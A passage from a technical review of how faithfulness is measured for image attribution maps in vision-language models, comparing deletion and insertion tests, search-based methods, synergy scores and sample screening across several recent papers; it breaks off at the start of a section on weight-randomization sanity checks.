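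Shen found a similar effect with gradient-weighted attention on the larger Qwen model. The maps had a rank correlation of −0.153 with human attention when computed over all layers, and +0.171 when computed over just the last 12. Shen attributes the negative correlation to noise that builds up through the layers. Noise may contribute, but alone it should bring the correlation toward zero, not well below it, so something more systematic must be lowering the scores of important regions.

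### The model and the questions

In the table, the ranking of integrated attributions and Grad-CAM also reverses between models. Integrated attributions score better on LLaVA-1.5, with a deletion area of 0.401 against 0.679, but worse on LLaVA-OneVision, with 0.576 against 0.341. LLaVA-OneVision reads the image at more than one resolution, so each part of the image corresponds to several sets of visual tokens. Xing and colleagues warn that this makes it unreliable to match the model's internal features to places in the image. A method that uses those features can therefore lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its basic idea. An optimized mask avoids the problem because it changes the pixels before any encoder runs.

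The Token Activation Map (TAM) has the opposite pattern. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, tested maps for single words in captions. On LLaVA-1.5, TAM was the worst of four methods by both deletion and insertion. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, it was second only to the researchers' own method. They suggest that TAM works only on stronger models because it uses activations and doesn't measure what causes the answer.

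Yuan and colleagues make the most comparisons, testing seven older methods and their own, VTRACE, which follows influence from the image through the model's written reasoning to the answer. One older method, HETA, adds second derivatives to ordinary gradients to capture how tokens affect each other. On MMStar questions put to Qwen3-VL-8B, HETA had the lowest insertion area of all eight methods, 0.497. On InternVL3.5-8B it came third with 0.684, just behind another older method.

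Even for a single model, the best method depends on the questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the seven older methods by insertion was AttnLRP on two benchmarks, attention rollout on two and FlashTrace on two. (FlashTrace also follows influence through the reasoning, but only for a limited number of steps.) Rollout's two wins were on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which consist of college-level questions. When methods were scored by deletion instead, four of the other older methods beat rollout on MMMU.

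The size of the language model seems to matter less. Xing and colleagues tested their masks on versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and got deletion areas of 0.313, 0.305 and 0.304. Changing the vision encoder had a bigger effect. LLaVA-1.5 and Mini-Gemini can use the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but their deletion areas were 0.366 and 0.474. These results give some reason to expect findings from small models to hold for larger models in the same family, at least for this method, but little reason to compare deletion areas between families.

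### Ranking the image alone or with the text

Yuan and colleagues ran every test twice. In the image-only version, they ranked and removed visual tokens. In the joint version, they ranked visual and question tokens together, removing visual tokens by blurring the pixels and question tokens by replacing them with padding tokens. On MMStar with Qwen3-VL-8B, switching from the image-only to the joint version changed which of the older methods scored best.

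| Map | Image-only insertion | Joint insertion |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.529 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.554 |
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.501 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.581 |

The joint version ranks words and image patches together, so its results depend on how large a method's word scores are relative to its patch scores. This doesn't affect the image-only version. Many methods score words much higher than patches. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the baselines had almost no image tokens in the top tenth of the joint ranking, while about a quarter of VTRACE's top tenth came from the image. On MMStar with InternVL3.5-8B, rollout's insertion area was 0.681 in the image-only version, close to the leaders, but 0.537 in the joint version, where only one method did worse.

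VTRACE sets the balance between image and text by measuring it. Let D be the fall in the answer's log-probability when padding replaces the image, the text or both. The image's contribution is then

φ_image = ½ · [D_image + (D_both − D_text)]

The image's contribution is the average of what it adds with the text present and what it adds with the text removed. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that their total matches this contribution. This scaling changes the joint ranking but not the image-only ranking.

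The calibration uses almost the same quantity as the test, which gives VTRACE a small built-in advantage in the joint version. Without the calibration, its average joint insertion area falls only from 0.610 to 0.602, and its deletion area rises from 0.187 to 0.200. Most of VTRACE's performance comes from adding up all the paths through the reasoning. Without that step, its joint insertion area drops to 0.470.

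The image-only result is the relevant one for a map laid over a picture. A method can do well in the joint version by finding the important words in the question, even if it highlights the wrong part of the picture.

### Scoring the amounts as well as the order

The Magnitude Aligned Scores that Yuan and colleagues report test the size of the numbers in a map. Write r for the normalized target score at some step and m for the share of the map's total that is still visible in the image. The score for deletion is the area under

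r + |r − m|

and lower is better. For insertion it is the area under

r − |r − m|

and higher is better.

If r is below m during deletion, the first formula simplifies to m, so the score depends only on the map and not on the model's response. In the earlier example, where removing A brings r down to 0.25, the map that gives A 70% of the total scores 0.30 at that step and the flatter map scores 0.72. Concentrating the map further improves the score only until m falls to r. A map that gave A 99% would have m = 0.01, a gap of 0.24 and a score of 0.49.

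On MMStar in the image-only version, VTRACE ranks first by both ordinary insertion area and the magnitude-aligned score, but the order of the older methods again depends on which score is used. By ordinary insertion area, AttnLRP leads them with 0.563, followed by FlashTrace (0.555) and rollout (0.539). By the magnitude-aligned score, FlashTrace leads them with 0.410, followed by rollout (0.399) and AttnLRP (0.392).

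Testing the amounts in a heat map is reasonable, because people read a deep red as much more than a pale orange. But the score assumes that a region with half of the map's total should account for half of the answer's probability. In the photograph with two dogs, a fair map for "Is there a dog?" gives each dog 50%. Removing one dog leaves the answer unchanged, so r = 1, while m = 0.5. The formula gives 1.5, which Yuan and colleagues cap at 1. The map gets the worst possible score at that step because it gives the two dogs equal weight.

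### How much of the image to remove

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, by Shen, Gong and colleagues, plots the whole curve but tabulates scores only for masks covering 10%, 20% and 30% of the image. It leaves larger masks out of the table because they make the image unlike a real one, and because the score may already be so low that removing more hardly changes it. The paper supports this choice with a first-order approximation, in which a small change to the image changes the score in proportion to the gradient. Replacing a tenth of an image isn't a small change in this sense, but it is closer to one than replacing nine tenths.

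The cutoff can still determine which method wins. These are the insertion results of Gong and colleagues on OpenPSG, a dataset of photographs annotated with objects and their relations. On the scale used here, 0 is the blank image and 100 is the full image. Their own map adds up what each visual token contributes directly to the answer's score.

| Map | 5% restored | 15% restored | 30% restored |
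|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | −11.77 | 3.93 | 39.66 |
| Gong and colleagues | −2.71 | 9.18 | 35.87 |
| TAM | −3.69 | 8.40 | 30.92 |
| Attention rollout | −8.38 | −2.75 | 24.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −7.12 | −2.33 | 16.10 |
| Raw attention | −7.13 | −6.46 | 10.56 |

AttnLRP is last at 5% and first at 30%. It may spread its first few patches over several objects, so that none is recognizable until more of the image is restored, but the results can't confirm this. In the deletion test on the same images, TAM is second at 5% and behind four other maps in this table at 30%. No single method is best across these results, even though one team ran everything on one model.

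In other cases the order stays the same and only the margin changes. The evidence-recomposition method averages maps from several resized copies of an image and subtracts patterns that come from earlier words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring 10% of the image raised the log-probability of an object word by 2.209 with this method's ranking and by 2.000 with TAM's. At 30% the gains were nearly equal, at 2.825 and 2.792. In the deletion test, the evidence-recomposition method's lead was about as large at 30% as at 10%. Deleting 30% reduced the word's probability to roughly a tenth of its original value with both rankings (geometric averages of 0.09 and 0.11), and it could still have fallen further.

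An early cutoff also favors small pieces of evidence. With 256 visual tokens, a 5% budget covers about 13, which is plenty for a distant racket that fills two. But if the model answers from the court, which fills half the picture, removing 13 tokens of clay leaves more than a hundred. The answer stays the same, so a faithful map that ranks the court first scores poorly. Running the curve to the end would show that the answer eventually fails, although most of the masked images along the way would look very odd. Testers can easily publish both results because the full curve includes the early part, as the evidence-recomposition paper does.

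### Regions, steps and ties

The number of steps limits how low the deletion area can go. Even if the score falls from 1 to 0 at the first of n steps, the first strip under the curve has an average height of one half, so the area is 1/(2n). That is 0.125 with 4 regions and 0.025 with 20. This limit matters little with the 20 groups that Yuan and colleagues use. But if an image has 256 visual tokens, each of those groups contains about 13, and the test gives the same result whether a map ranked the racket first or thirteenth.

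Chen and colleagues varied the size of the regions directly. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into superpixels, small patches whose borders follow edges in the picture. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, going from 36 regions to 50 and then 64 raised the insertion area from 0.687 to 0.690 and then 0.701, while the deletion area went from 0.459 to 0.451 and then 0.460. These changes are tiny compared with EAGLE's lead over the other methods, so within this range the number of regions doesn't explain why it wins.

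The shape of the highlighted region probably matters more. Suppose two maps both place their top 10% on a racket and its surroundings, one as a solid patch and the other as scattered points. Removing the patch takes the racket away, but removing the points leaves pixels in between from which the encoder can still recognize it. Smoothing the second map would improve its deletion area without adding any information about the model.

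Many methods set negative scores to zero, as Gong and colleagues do, which can produce a sparse map with much of the image tied at zero. The test still has to remove the tied regions in some order, and the sorting program may determine that order (top left to bottom right, for example). Results after the last nonzero region is removed then depend on an arbitrary order. Setting negative scores to zero also gives a region that counts against the answer the same score as one that has no effect.

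Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, which may hurt some methods. AttnLRP can give a region a negative score to show that it makes the answer less likely. If that score is large in absolute size, the region goes to the top of the ranking, and removing it makes the answer more likely. VTRACE never produces negative scores, so this rule can't hurt it. The tables don't show how much the rule hurts AttnLRP.

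### Methods that search for the score

EAGLE has some of the largest leads in these comparisons. Chen and colleagues report that it improves insertion by an average of 20.0% for captions and 20.6% for questions about images, and deletion by 13.4% and 8.1%. The margin depends heavily on which words count toward the target score. The insertion gains on the four models average only about 5% for whole answers to MMVP questions, but about 18% for "sensitive" tokens, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked.

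EAGLE finds its ranking by searching. For a set of regions S, it computes

F(S) = Σₜ P(aₜ | only S shown) + Σₜ [1 − P(aₜ | S removed)]

where the sums run over the chosen words of the answer, and every probability also depends on the question and the earlier words. It starts with the region that gives the highest F, adds the region that raises F the most, and continues until all regions have a place. With 64 regions that means trying 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets.

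The goal of the search is to make the sum of F over all the steps as large as possible. Showing only the top k regions is step k of an insertion test, and removing them is step k of a deletion test. With Iₖ and Dₖ as the summed probabilities at those steps and q as the number of words,

Σₖ F(Rₖ) = Σₖ (Iₖ − Dₖ) + a constant

where Rₖ is the set of the top k regions and the constant is q times the number of steps. Apart from small differences at the ends of the curves, this is the insertion area minus the deletion area. EAGLE therefore searches for a high value of almost exactly the quantity that Chen and colleagues use to compare it with other methods, none of which gets to search for that quantity in the same way.

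Their own experiment shows the effect. They ran the search on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with only one half of F at a time and scored the results on captions.

| Search uses | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Showing regions only | 0.525 | 0.698 |
| Removing regions only | 0.461 | 0.618 |
| Both | 0.460 | 0.701 |

Each half improves the score on its matching test. With only the first half, EAGLE would score worse on the deletion test than the optimized masks, which score 0.507.

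Testing the optimized masks is circular in the same way, because the search that produces them also works by removing and restoring regions. Xing and colleagues also chose the weight of a term that steadies the early stages of the search by comparing deletion and insertion areas on the same benchmarks they report. With a weight of 0.1, the masks beat integrated attributions on MMVP, with a deletion area of 0.366 against 0.401. With a weight of 1, the masks would lose, because their deletion area would be 0.514.

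Both methods have a good defense. If a faithful map is one whose top regions have large effects on the answer, measuring those effects and ranking regions by them is the most direct way to make one, so it would be odd to mark a method down for doing this. A search also indicates roughly how high a score is possible, which helps in judging faster methods.

The search optimizes the measured effect, which includes any effects of the replacement itself. Some of the 2,080 masked images will lower the score because of their particular pattern of holes, and a search for the biggest drop will tend to pick those. The final test uses the same kind of holes, so it rewards the same unintended effects.

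The two papers' results suggest that the worry is real. In their own test on LLaVA-1.5 and MMVP, Xing and colleagues' masks had an insertion area 0.445 higher than their deletion area. When Chen and colleagues ran the same method on the same model and benchmark, the gap was 0.002 for whole answers and 0.004 for sensitive tokens, which is hardly better than chance. Xing and colleagues normalize their scores, but this would raise the 0.004 to roughly 0.02 at most, because sensitive tokens change by at least 0.2. Other differences could be responsible. Xing and colleagues kept only questions whose answers clearly depended on the image, and Chen and colleagues may not have tuned a rival method as well. The method also did better in some of Chen and colleagues' other tests, with a gap of 0.134 for single caption words on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Still, the original result is not strong evidence of faithfulness,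 because the gap almost disappeared when another group set up the test.

The remedy is to score a map with a method that its search didn't use. A tester could search with blur and score with inpainting, or search by changing pixels and score by removing visual tokens. If the ranking depends on what the regions contain, the leading method should keep most of its lead. Chen and colleagues also report that, for object words on LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's highest point falls inside the object's box 81% of the time, compared with 66% for the optimized masks and 18% for TAM. This test is independent of the search, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Images with known evidence would be a better check, because they are also independent of the search and test what the model used.

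### Random and centered control maps

None of the main comparison tables in these six papers includes a random map, which would show the score of a ranking that carries no information. In theory, random rankings have equal insertion and deletion areas on average, but only when the curves are unmodified. Yuan and colleagues replace the deletion curve with its running minimum and the insertion curve with its running maximum. Suppose a random map gives deletion scores of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the same insertion scores in reverse order. Both areas are 0.525. After the adjustment, the deletion area is 0.45 and the insertion area is 0.60, so the random map appears to beat chance by 0.15, the difference between the two areas.

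Some published leads are smaller than that. ReAGent, which replaces random sets of tokens and records how the answer's probability changes, has an insertion area of 0.505 and a deletion area of 0.458 on MMStar with Qwen3-VL-8B, a difference of 0.047. HETA's difference is 0.034. Nobody knows how far above zero a random map would score on real images, so nobody can tell from the table whether these two methods found anything. VTRACE's difference of 0.248 is more convincing, but it would also be easier to interpret if the table had a row for a random map.

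A centered control map is a smooth, compact blob in the middle of the picture, the same for every image and question. It is a tougher control than a random map because photographers tend to put their subject near the center, so the blob will often cover the object in question, and removing that region will often hurt the answer. It also lets a tester check how much of a method's score comes from having one solid patch in a likely place. If Grad-CAM doesn't beat the blob, its score is no evidence that its maps reflect anything about the particular model or question.

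Shen's table includes one map made without the model, the average of where people looked when they answered the same questions. After 30% of the image had been deleted or inserted, this human attention map scored better than GLIMPSE, the best computed map, on both deletion area (0.589 against 0.617, where lower is better) and insertion area (0.502 against 0.424, where higher is better). Shen treats the human map as a stand-in for the ideal explanation. The result also shows that a map made with no access to the model can score best in a removal test, as long as it covers the objects the question is about.

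## When the answer does not depend on the image

A correct region map can score badly if the question's wording is enough for the answer. Suppose a model can say yes from either the wording or the racket alone, an extreme case of redundancy. A map that marks the racket is correct in that the racket is sufficient. But the tester removes parts of the image and leaves the question in place, so the target score stays at 1 throughout. The deletion area is therefore 1, the worst possible result, and the insertion area is also 1, which is the best possible result for that test. Ky and colleagues work through this case and point out that a random map would also get full marks for insertion. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives every map 0. Rescaling isn't possible, because the full-image and empty-image scores are equal and the formula divides by zero.

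Flat curves don't change the ranking of methods by themselves. If a fifth of the images in a test produce flat curves, the gaps between the methods' average areas shrink by a fifth. But flat curves can make absolute scores misleading, so a tester who rejects a map because its deletion area is 0.9 may be rejecting a good one.

### What remains when the object is gone

Ky and colleagues got a nearly flat deletion curve from the human-drawn box around the tennis racket, which they attribute to the wording. But the curve would look the same if the model had inferred its answer from the court. Blanking the whole image can distinguish between the two explanations.

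In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit. Their main test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark for whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph. The table gives their results for the questions whose correct answer is yes.

| Edit | Share of "yes" answers, by model | Average probability of "yes" |
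|---|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% | 0.93 |
| Object's pixels black | 67% to 94% | 0.77 |
| Object's whole box black | 44% to 84% | 0.61 |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one | 27% to 63% | 0.60 |
| Whole image black | – | 0.47 |

The scene supplies part of the answer. Lan and colleagues tried the replacement on six of the models, and even the best one still said yes to 27% of the questions, although the correct answer was always no. But the object supplies more than the scene does. The whole image raises the average probability of "yes" by 0.46, and blacking out the object's box removes 0.32 of that, or about 70%. So on an average POPE question, a map that marks the object would produce a large drop, and the racket's flat curve is not typical.

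The wording of the racket question alone is unlikely to have made the model say yes. With a black image, accuracy on POPE fell to between 50% and 57%, and guessing gives 50%. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", five of the seven models never said yes to a black image, including LLaVA-1.5, which Ky and colleagues also tested. If the racket question is like these, the model said yes because of the rest of the photograph. Ky and colleagues used blur instead of black, so even a fully blurred court may suggest tennis.

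Lan and colleagues also blacked out three quarters of each image, regardless of where the object was. Accuracy on POPE fell from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%, which they consider small for so much damage. The drop looks larger given that guessing would score 50%. LLaVA-1.5's fall from 94% to 76% is about 40% of the way to that level. Half of the questions are also about objects that aren't in the picture, which blacking out parts of it can't hide.

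The result was different on A-OKVQA, another benchmark in the study, where the wording does help. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives 25%, but the models scored 38% to 51% with a black image.

### How often the region makes no difference

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the same thing one question at a time, using a Visual Sensitivity Index:

1. A parser picks out the main thing the question asks about, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?"
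2. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a description, draws a box around it, and SAM, a program that outlines objects, narrows the box to the object's shape.
3. The tester blurs that shape and runs the model on the original and the blurred image.
4. The index compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the probability of a token with the original image and q its probability with the blurred one, then

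index = Σ p · log(p / q)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. An index of 0 means that the blur changed nothing. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. That allows for more movement than the word suggests. If blurring the object lowers "yes" from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises "no" from 0.10 to 0.20, the index is 0.037, and the sample still counts as insensitive.

The study covers six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four benchmarks: POPE, MMVP, MMStar and HallusionBench, which has many questions about charts and figures. On MMStar, Zhang blurred only whole images, because the object finder was unreliable on diagrams. On the other three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. POPE usually had the lowest share and HallusionBench the highest.

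Answers that don't depend on the region are much more common than answers that don't depend on the image at all. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, 41.5% of answers were insensitive to blurring the region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image. Most of the region-insensitive answers therefore depend on some part of the image other than the one the question names, like the yes that came from the court. A faithful map of such an answer would highlight areas outside the annotator's box.

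The exact percentages depend partly on the cutoff. Zhang found no natural gap between sensitive and insensitive samples, and a cutoff of 0.01 lowers the 41.5% to 24.5%. Zhang argues that the headline range doesn't depend on the cutoff, but the supporting check measured error rates rather than the share of insensitive samples. Some samples may also have been counted as insensitive for reasons unrelated to vision. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 333 of the 500 POPE questions by repeating one meaningless token, and Zhang kept these samples when computing the shares. A model that malfunctions in the same way with and without the blur will look insensitive.

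Different models tend to ignore the region on the same samples. The rank correlation of the index between two models averaged 0.40, and was 0.55 on POPE and 0.32 on HallusionBench. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the sample. This is partly true, but models can still differ considerably at a correlation of 0.40, so a tester can't screen samples with one model and assume that the result holds for another.

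### Questions that need no image

The wording matters more on some benchmarks than on POPE. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and put the questions to four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Part of that is luck, since a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing among four choices. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. At least one of the five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Having the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for one kind and by 77 for another.

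Ahmed and colleagues trace this to training. A model learns by lowering its loss, which is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability. They compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, the difference in loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Using the image can lower a model's loss by up to 0.69 on a type of question whose answers are evenly split between yes and no, but by at most 0.20 if 95% of the answers are yes. Training on questions with such lopsided answers rewards the model only slightly for using the image, and adding more questions of the same type won't change that.

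The form of the question also seems to affect how much a model uses the image. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions in open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. Attention to the object in question was 19% for open questions, about 12% for yes-or-no questions and 13% for multiple choice. These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because they come from a form of attention rollout, which is itself one of the maps in dispute. But the answers changed too. On GQA, a general set of questions about photographs, at least three models got more than 15% of the questions wrong in a closed form after answering them correctly in the open form. Most map tests use closed questions because they are easy to score, and these may be the questions on which models use the image least.

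### A wrong map or a model that did not look

A flat deletion curve can come from a bad map or from an answer that never depended on the image. Three measurements, all made with the question left in place, usually show which is the cause.

| Whole image blanked | Region removed | Region shown alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer holds | Answer holds | Answer holds | The answer doesn't depend on the image |
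| Answer fails | Answer fails | Answer holds | The region is necessary and sufficient |
| Answer fails | Answer holds | Answer holds | The region is sufficient, but something else can replace it |
| Answer fails | Answer fails | Answer fails | The region is necessary but needs other regions |
| Answer fails | Answer holds | Answer fails | The map marks the wrong region |

Only the last row is clear evidence against the map. When the answer doesn't depend on the image, the most faithful map would be blank. Few methods can produce a blank map, because programs usually rescale the scores so that the highest is always bright red. The map then misleads the reader no matter which region it marks, and a removal test can't show that one region is a worse choice than another.

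### The synergy score

Ky and colleagues propose a different remedy. They perturb both the image and the question, and measure how much the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words contribute together. They call this measure Synergistic Faithfulness. It requires a method that scores words as well as patches, so it cannot be used to test EAGLE or the optimized masks.

At each step the tester takes the top share k of the patches and the same share of the words, and obtains the target score after removing the patches and words together, the patches alone, and the words alone. Blur replaces the patches and padding tokens replace the words. The interaction is

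synergy in deletion = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

where f is the probability of the original answer. Suppose the answer starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.50 without the patches, to 0.30 without the words and to 0.10 without either. The separate falls are 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to 1.00, but the joint fall is only 0.80. The synergy is the difference, 0.20. It is positive because the patches and the words partly depend on each other, so that losing one makes the other less useful.

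The insertion version starts from a blurred image and a question made of padding:

synergy in insertion = f(both shown) − f(patches shown) − f(words shown) + f(nothing shown)

It is positive when the patches and the words together raise the answer's probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. The tester computes both quantities for k from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, averages each over the steps, then averages the two results.

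The formula approximates the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory of how much two players gain by working together. The index is a weighted average of the same four-part difference over every possible selection of the other players. Computing it is impossible with thousands of patches and words, so Ky and colleagues built a game with eight players: the set of top patches, the set of top words, and six mixed groups of the remaining patches and words. The six groups can be present or absent in 64 combinations. The synergy score uses only two of these, all present and all absent, which together carry 2/7 of the index's weight.

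On 200 examples, the score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full index and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281, so it works as an approximation. But the correlation was 0.90 even for random maps, because it measures only whether the two formulas give similar results for the same map. It can't show that a high value on either one means the map is faithful.

### The leaderboard

The main comparison tests eight methods and a random baseline on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B (the appendix lists the older InternVL2-2B instead). The questions come from CV-Bench, MMStar and RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE. The first column of numbers below is the overall synergy score. The other columns show the ordinary image test score (insertion area minus deletion area), as a simple average of the published results for the three datasets.

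| Map | Synergy | Image test, LLaVA-1.5 | Image test, InternVL | Image test, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.018 | 0.078 | −0.001 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.194 | 0.000 |
| TAM | 0.081 | −0.035 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | −0.044 | −0.049 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.001 |

The other four methods have synergy scores between 0.084 and 0.099. Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods, in which they include AttnLRP, are the most faithful, and that methods designed for vision-language assistants barely beat chance. The standard deviations are between 0.10 and 0.14, several times any method's lead over the random map. Much of that spread comes from differences between images and models, and thousands of paired comparisons make the averages quite precise. But a lead of 0.029 is too small to help much in choosing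 which map to trust for a single image.

The image test supports part of their conclusion. TAM and LLaVA-CAM score slightly below zero on both LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, so they do no better than chance there either. But the test doesn't support ranking AttnLRP level with rollout, whose image scores are more than twice as high on both models. AttnLRP is good at ranking words, scoring between 0.157 and 0.440 on all nine combinations of model and dataset in a similar test that removes and restores words. Its place at the top of the synergy ranking probably reflects how well it ranks words more than how well it ranks parts of the image. It may also have been at a disadvantage on images, because Ky and colleagues had to leave out a rule that its inventors recommend for vision encoders.

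All eight methods score almost exactly zero on average on Qwen2.5-VL. Redundancy does not seem to explain this, because flat curves would give zero for every image, and the scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A random ranking varies about as much on this model, whereas on LLaVA-1.5, rollout, TAM and LLaVA-CAM vary about three times as much as the random map or more. The Qwen2.5-VL maps therefore behave like shuffled maps. A mistake in matching the map's positions to the image patches would have this effect, but the published results can't confirm that this happened. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that TAM did well on the 7-billion-parameter version.

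### Three toy models

The score's behavior is easiest to see in a model where only one patch and one word matter. A perfect map ranks both first. The interaction is zero until both are in the top share k, and constant after that. A random map has each in the top share with probability k, so it has both with probability k². The average of k² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so a random map gets a third of the perfect map's score.

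If the model needs both the patch and the word, its answer has probability 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If each contributes half the probability, the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. If either is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

| Toy model | Synergy, perfect map | Synergy, random map | Image test, perfect map | Image test, random map |
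|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Contributions add | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −1 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

These figures ignore the small effects of using a finite number of steps. The last row is the redundant case that the synergy score was meant to handle. The ordinary image test doesn't distinguish a perfect map from a random one in this case, but the synergy score puts the perfect map below the random one. A map that ranks the decisive patch last would get 0 and beat them both. When contributions add, the ordinary test still distinguishes the perfect map, but the synergy score doesn't. If the model ignores the image completely, both tests give every map 0.

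The synergy score also combines how well a method ranks patches with how well it ranks words. When both the patch and the word are needed, a method that ranks the words perfectly and the patches at random averages 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a method that ranks both at random. A region map can therefore look better than chance because of a word ranking that its reader never sees.

Ky and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. They designed the score to reward only evidence that works jointly, so it is meant to give zero for additive contributions. They also chose datasets whose makers had tried to remove questions answerable from the wording, which should make redundant cases rare. But if such cases are rare in these datasets, the ordinary image test works there too, which removes the main reason to replace it. If they are common, the new score penalizes good maps. The score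 is useful for finding out whether an answer combined picture and question, but much less useful for choosing a region map.

### Must image and word rankings agree?

Ky and colleagues give another argument against the ordinary tests. They ranked the nine methods (random included) by the image test and again by the word test. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.06: of the 36 possible pairs of methods, 17 came out in the same order in both tests and 19 in opposite orders. They call this an evaluation collapse.

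Both rankings can be valid even if they disagree. One test checks whether a method finds the important patches, and the other checks whether it finds the important words. A method can be good at one and poor at the other, as AttnLRP seems to be. Nine methods are also too few to measure agreement well. On MMStar, even a correlation of 0.50 isn't significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the tests. The image scores on Qwen2.5-VL are too close to zero to rank anything. In the word test on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, the random baseline scored −0.633, although random rankings should average zero. RePOPE's questions are worded almost identically, so if the program used the same "random" order each time, it could have put the decisive word near the end in almost every question. A baseline that far from zero, whatever the cause, makes the other word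 scores for that model and dataset hard to interpret.

### Screening out insensitive samples

The practical fix is to screen the questions before testing any map, as Xing and colleagues did, which removed more than half of each benchmark. Screening needs only two model runs per question, one with the full image and one with the image blanked, but it has to be repeated for each model and each form of the question.

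To screen out answers that do not depend on the image, it is better to blank the whole image than only the region the question names. Screening by region, as Zhang's index would do, throws out every case in which the model answered from another part of the image, such as the court. Those are the cases where a faithful map and a plausible one differ, so a test without them would favor maps that outline the object.

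The check should also use the probability of the model's own answer, not whether that answer is correct. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure that drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it kept 25% of MMMU-Pro, 26% of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 23% of MicroVQA, which is about microscope images. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But lucky guesses alone can remove many questions. If three models guess independently among four choices, at least one is right 58% of the time. The set of remaining questions also depends on which models are compared, since adding another can only shrink it. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against comparing the scores with those of models outside the group.

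Such screening can also leave an unusual set of questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the MicroVQA questions that remained, below the 20% expected from guessing among five choices. The screening had removed questions whose wording suggests the right answer and kept those whose wording suggests a wrong one. A model's behavior and the quality of its maps may not be typical on such questions.

Screening by probability has a milder form of the same problem. In Zhang's study, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of POPE samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. Zhang blurred regions, so the figures may differ for whole images, but dropping insensitive samples could remove a large share of the model's mistakes. People often look at a map because they suspect a mistake. After screening, a good score means that the map is reliable when the model has used the image, but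 a user with a single answer doesn't know whether it has. Testers should therefore publish the share of questions they dropped. A program that displays maps could use the same two-run check and show a warning instead of a map when the image made no difference.

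## Randomizing the model's weights to see whether the map changes

Unlike removal tests, which change the image but not the model, the randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the image and replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers.

The main version of the test by Adebayo and colleagues is a cascade. The tester randomizes the layer nearest the output and recomputes the map, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left. The tester compares each new map with the original and plots their similarity against the number of randomized layers. The tester can also randomize a single layer and leave the others unchanged, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, a photograph classifier that they randomized in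 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

Another variant randomizes the labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of them. On new images, these networks did no better than random guessing. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't show how images relate to their labels. Their example is a map of a CT scan that stays the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

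### Which methods passed on image classifiers

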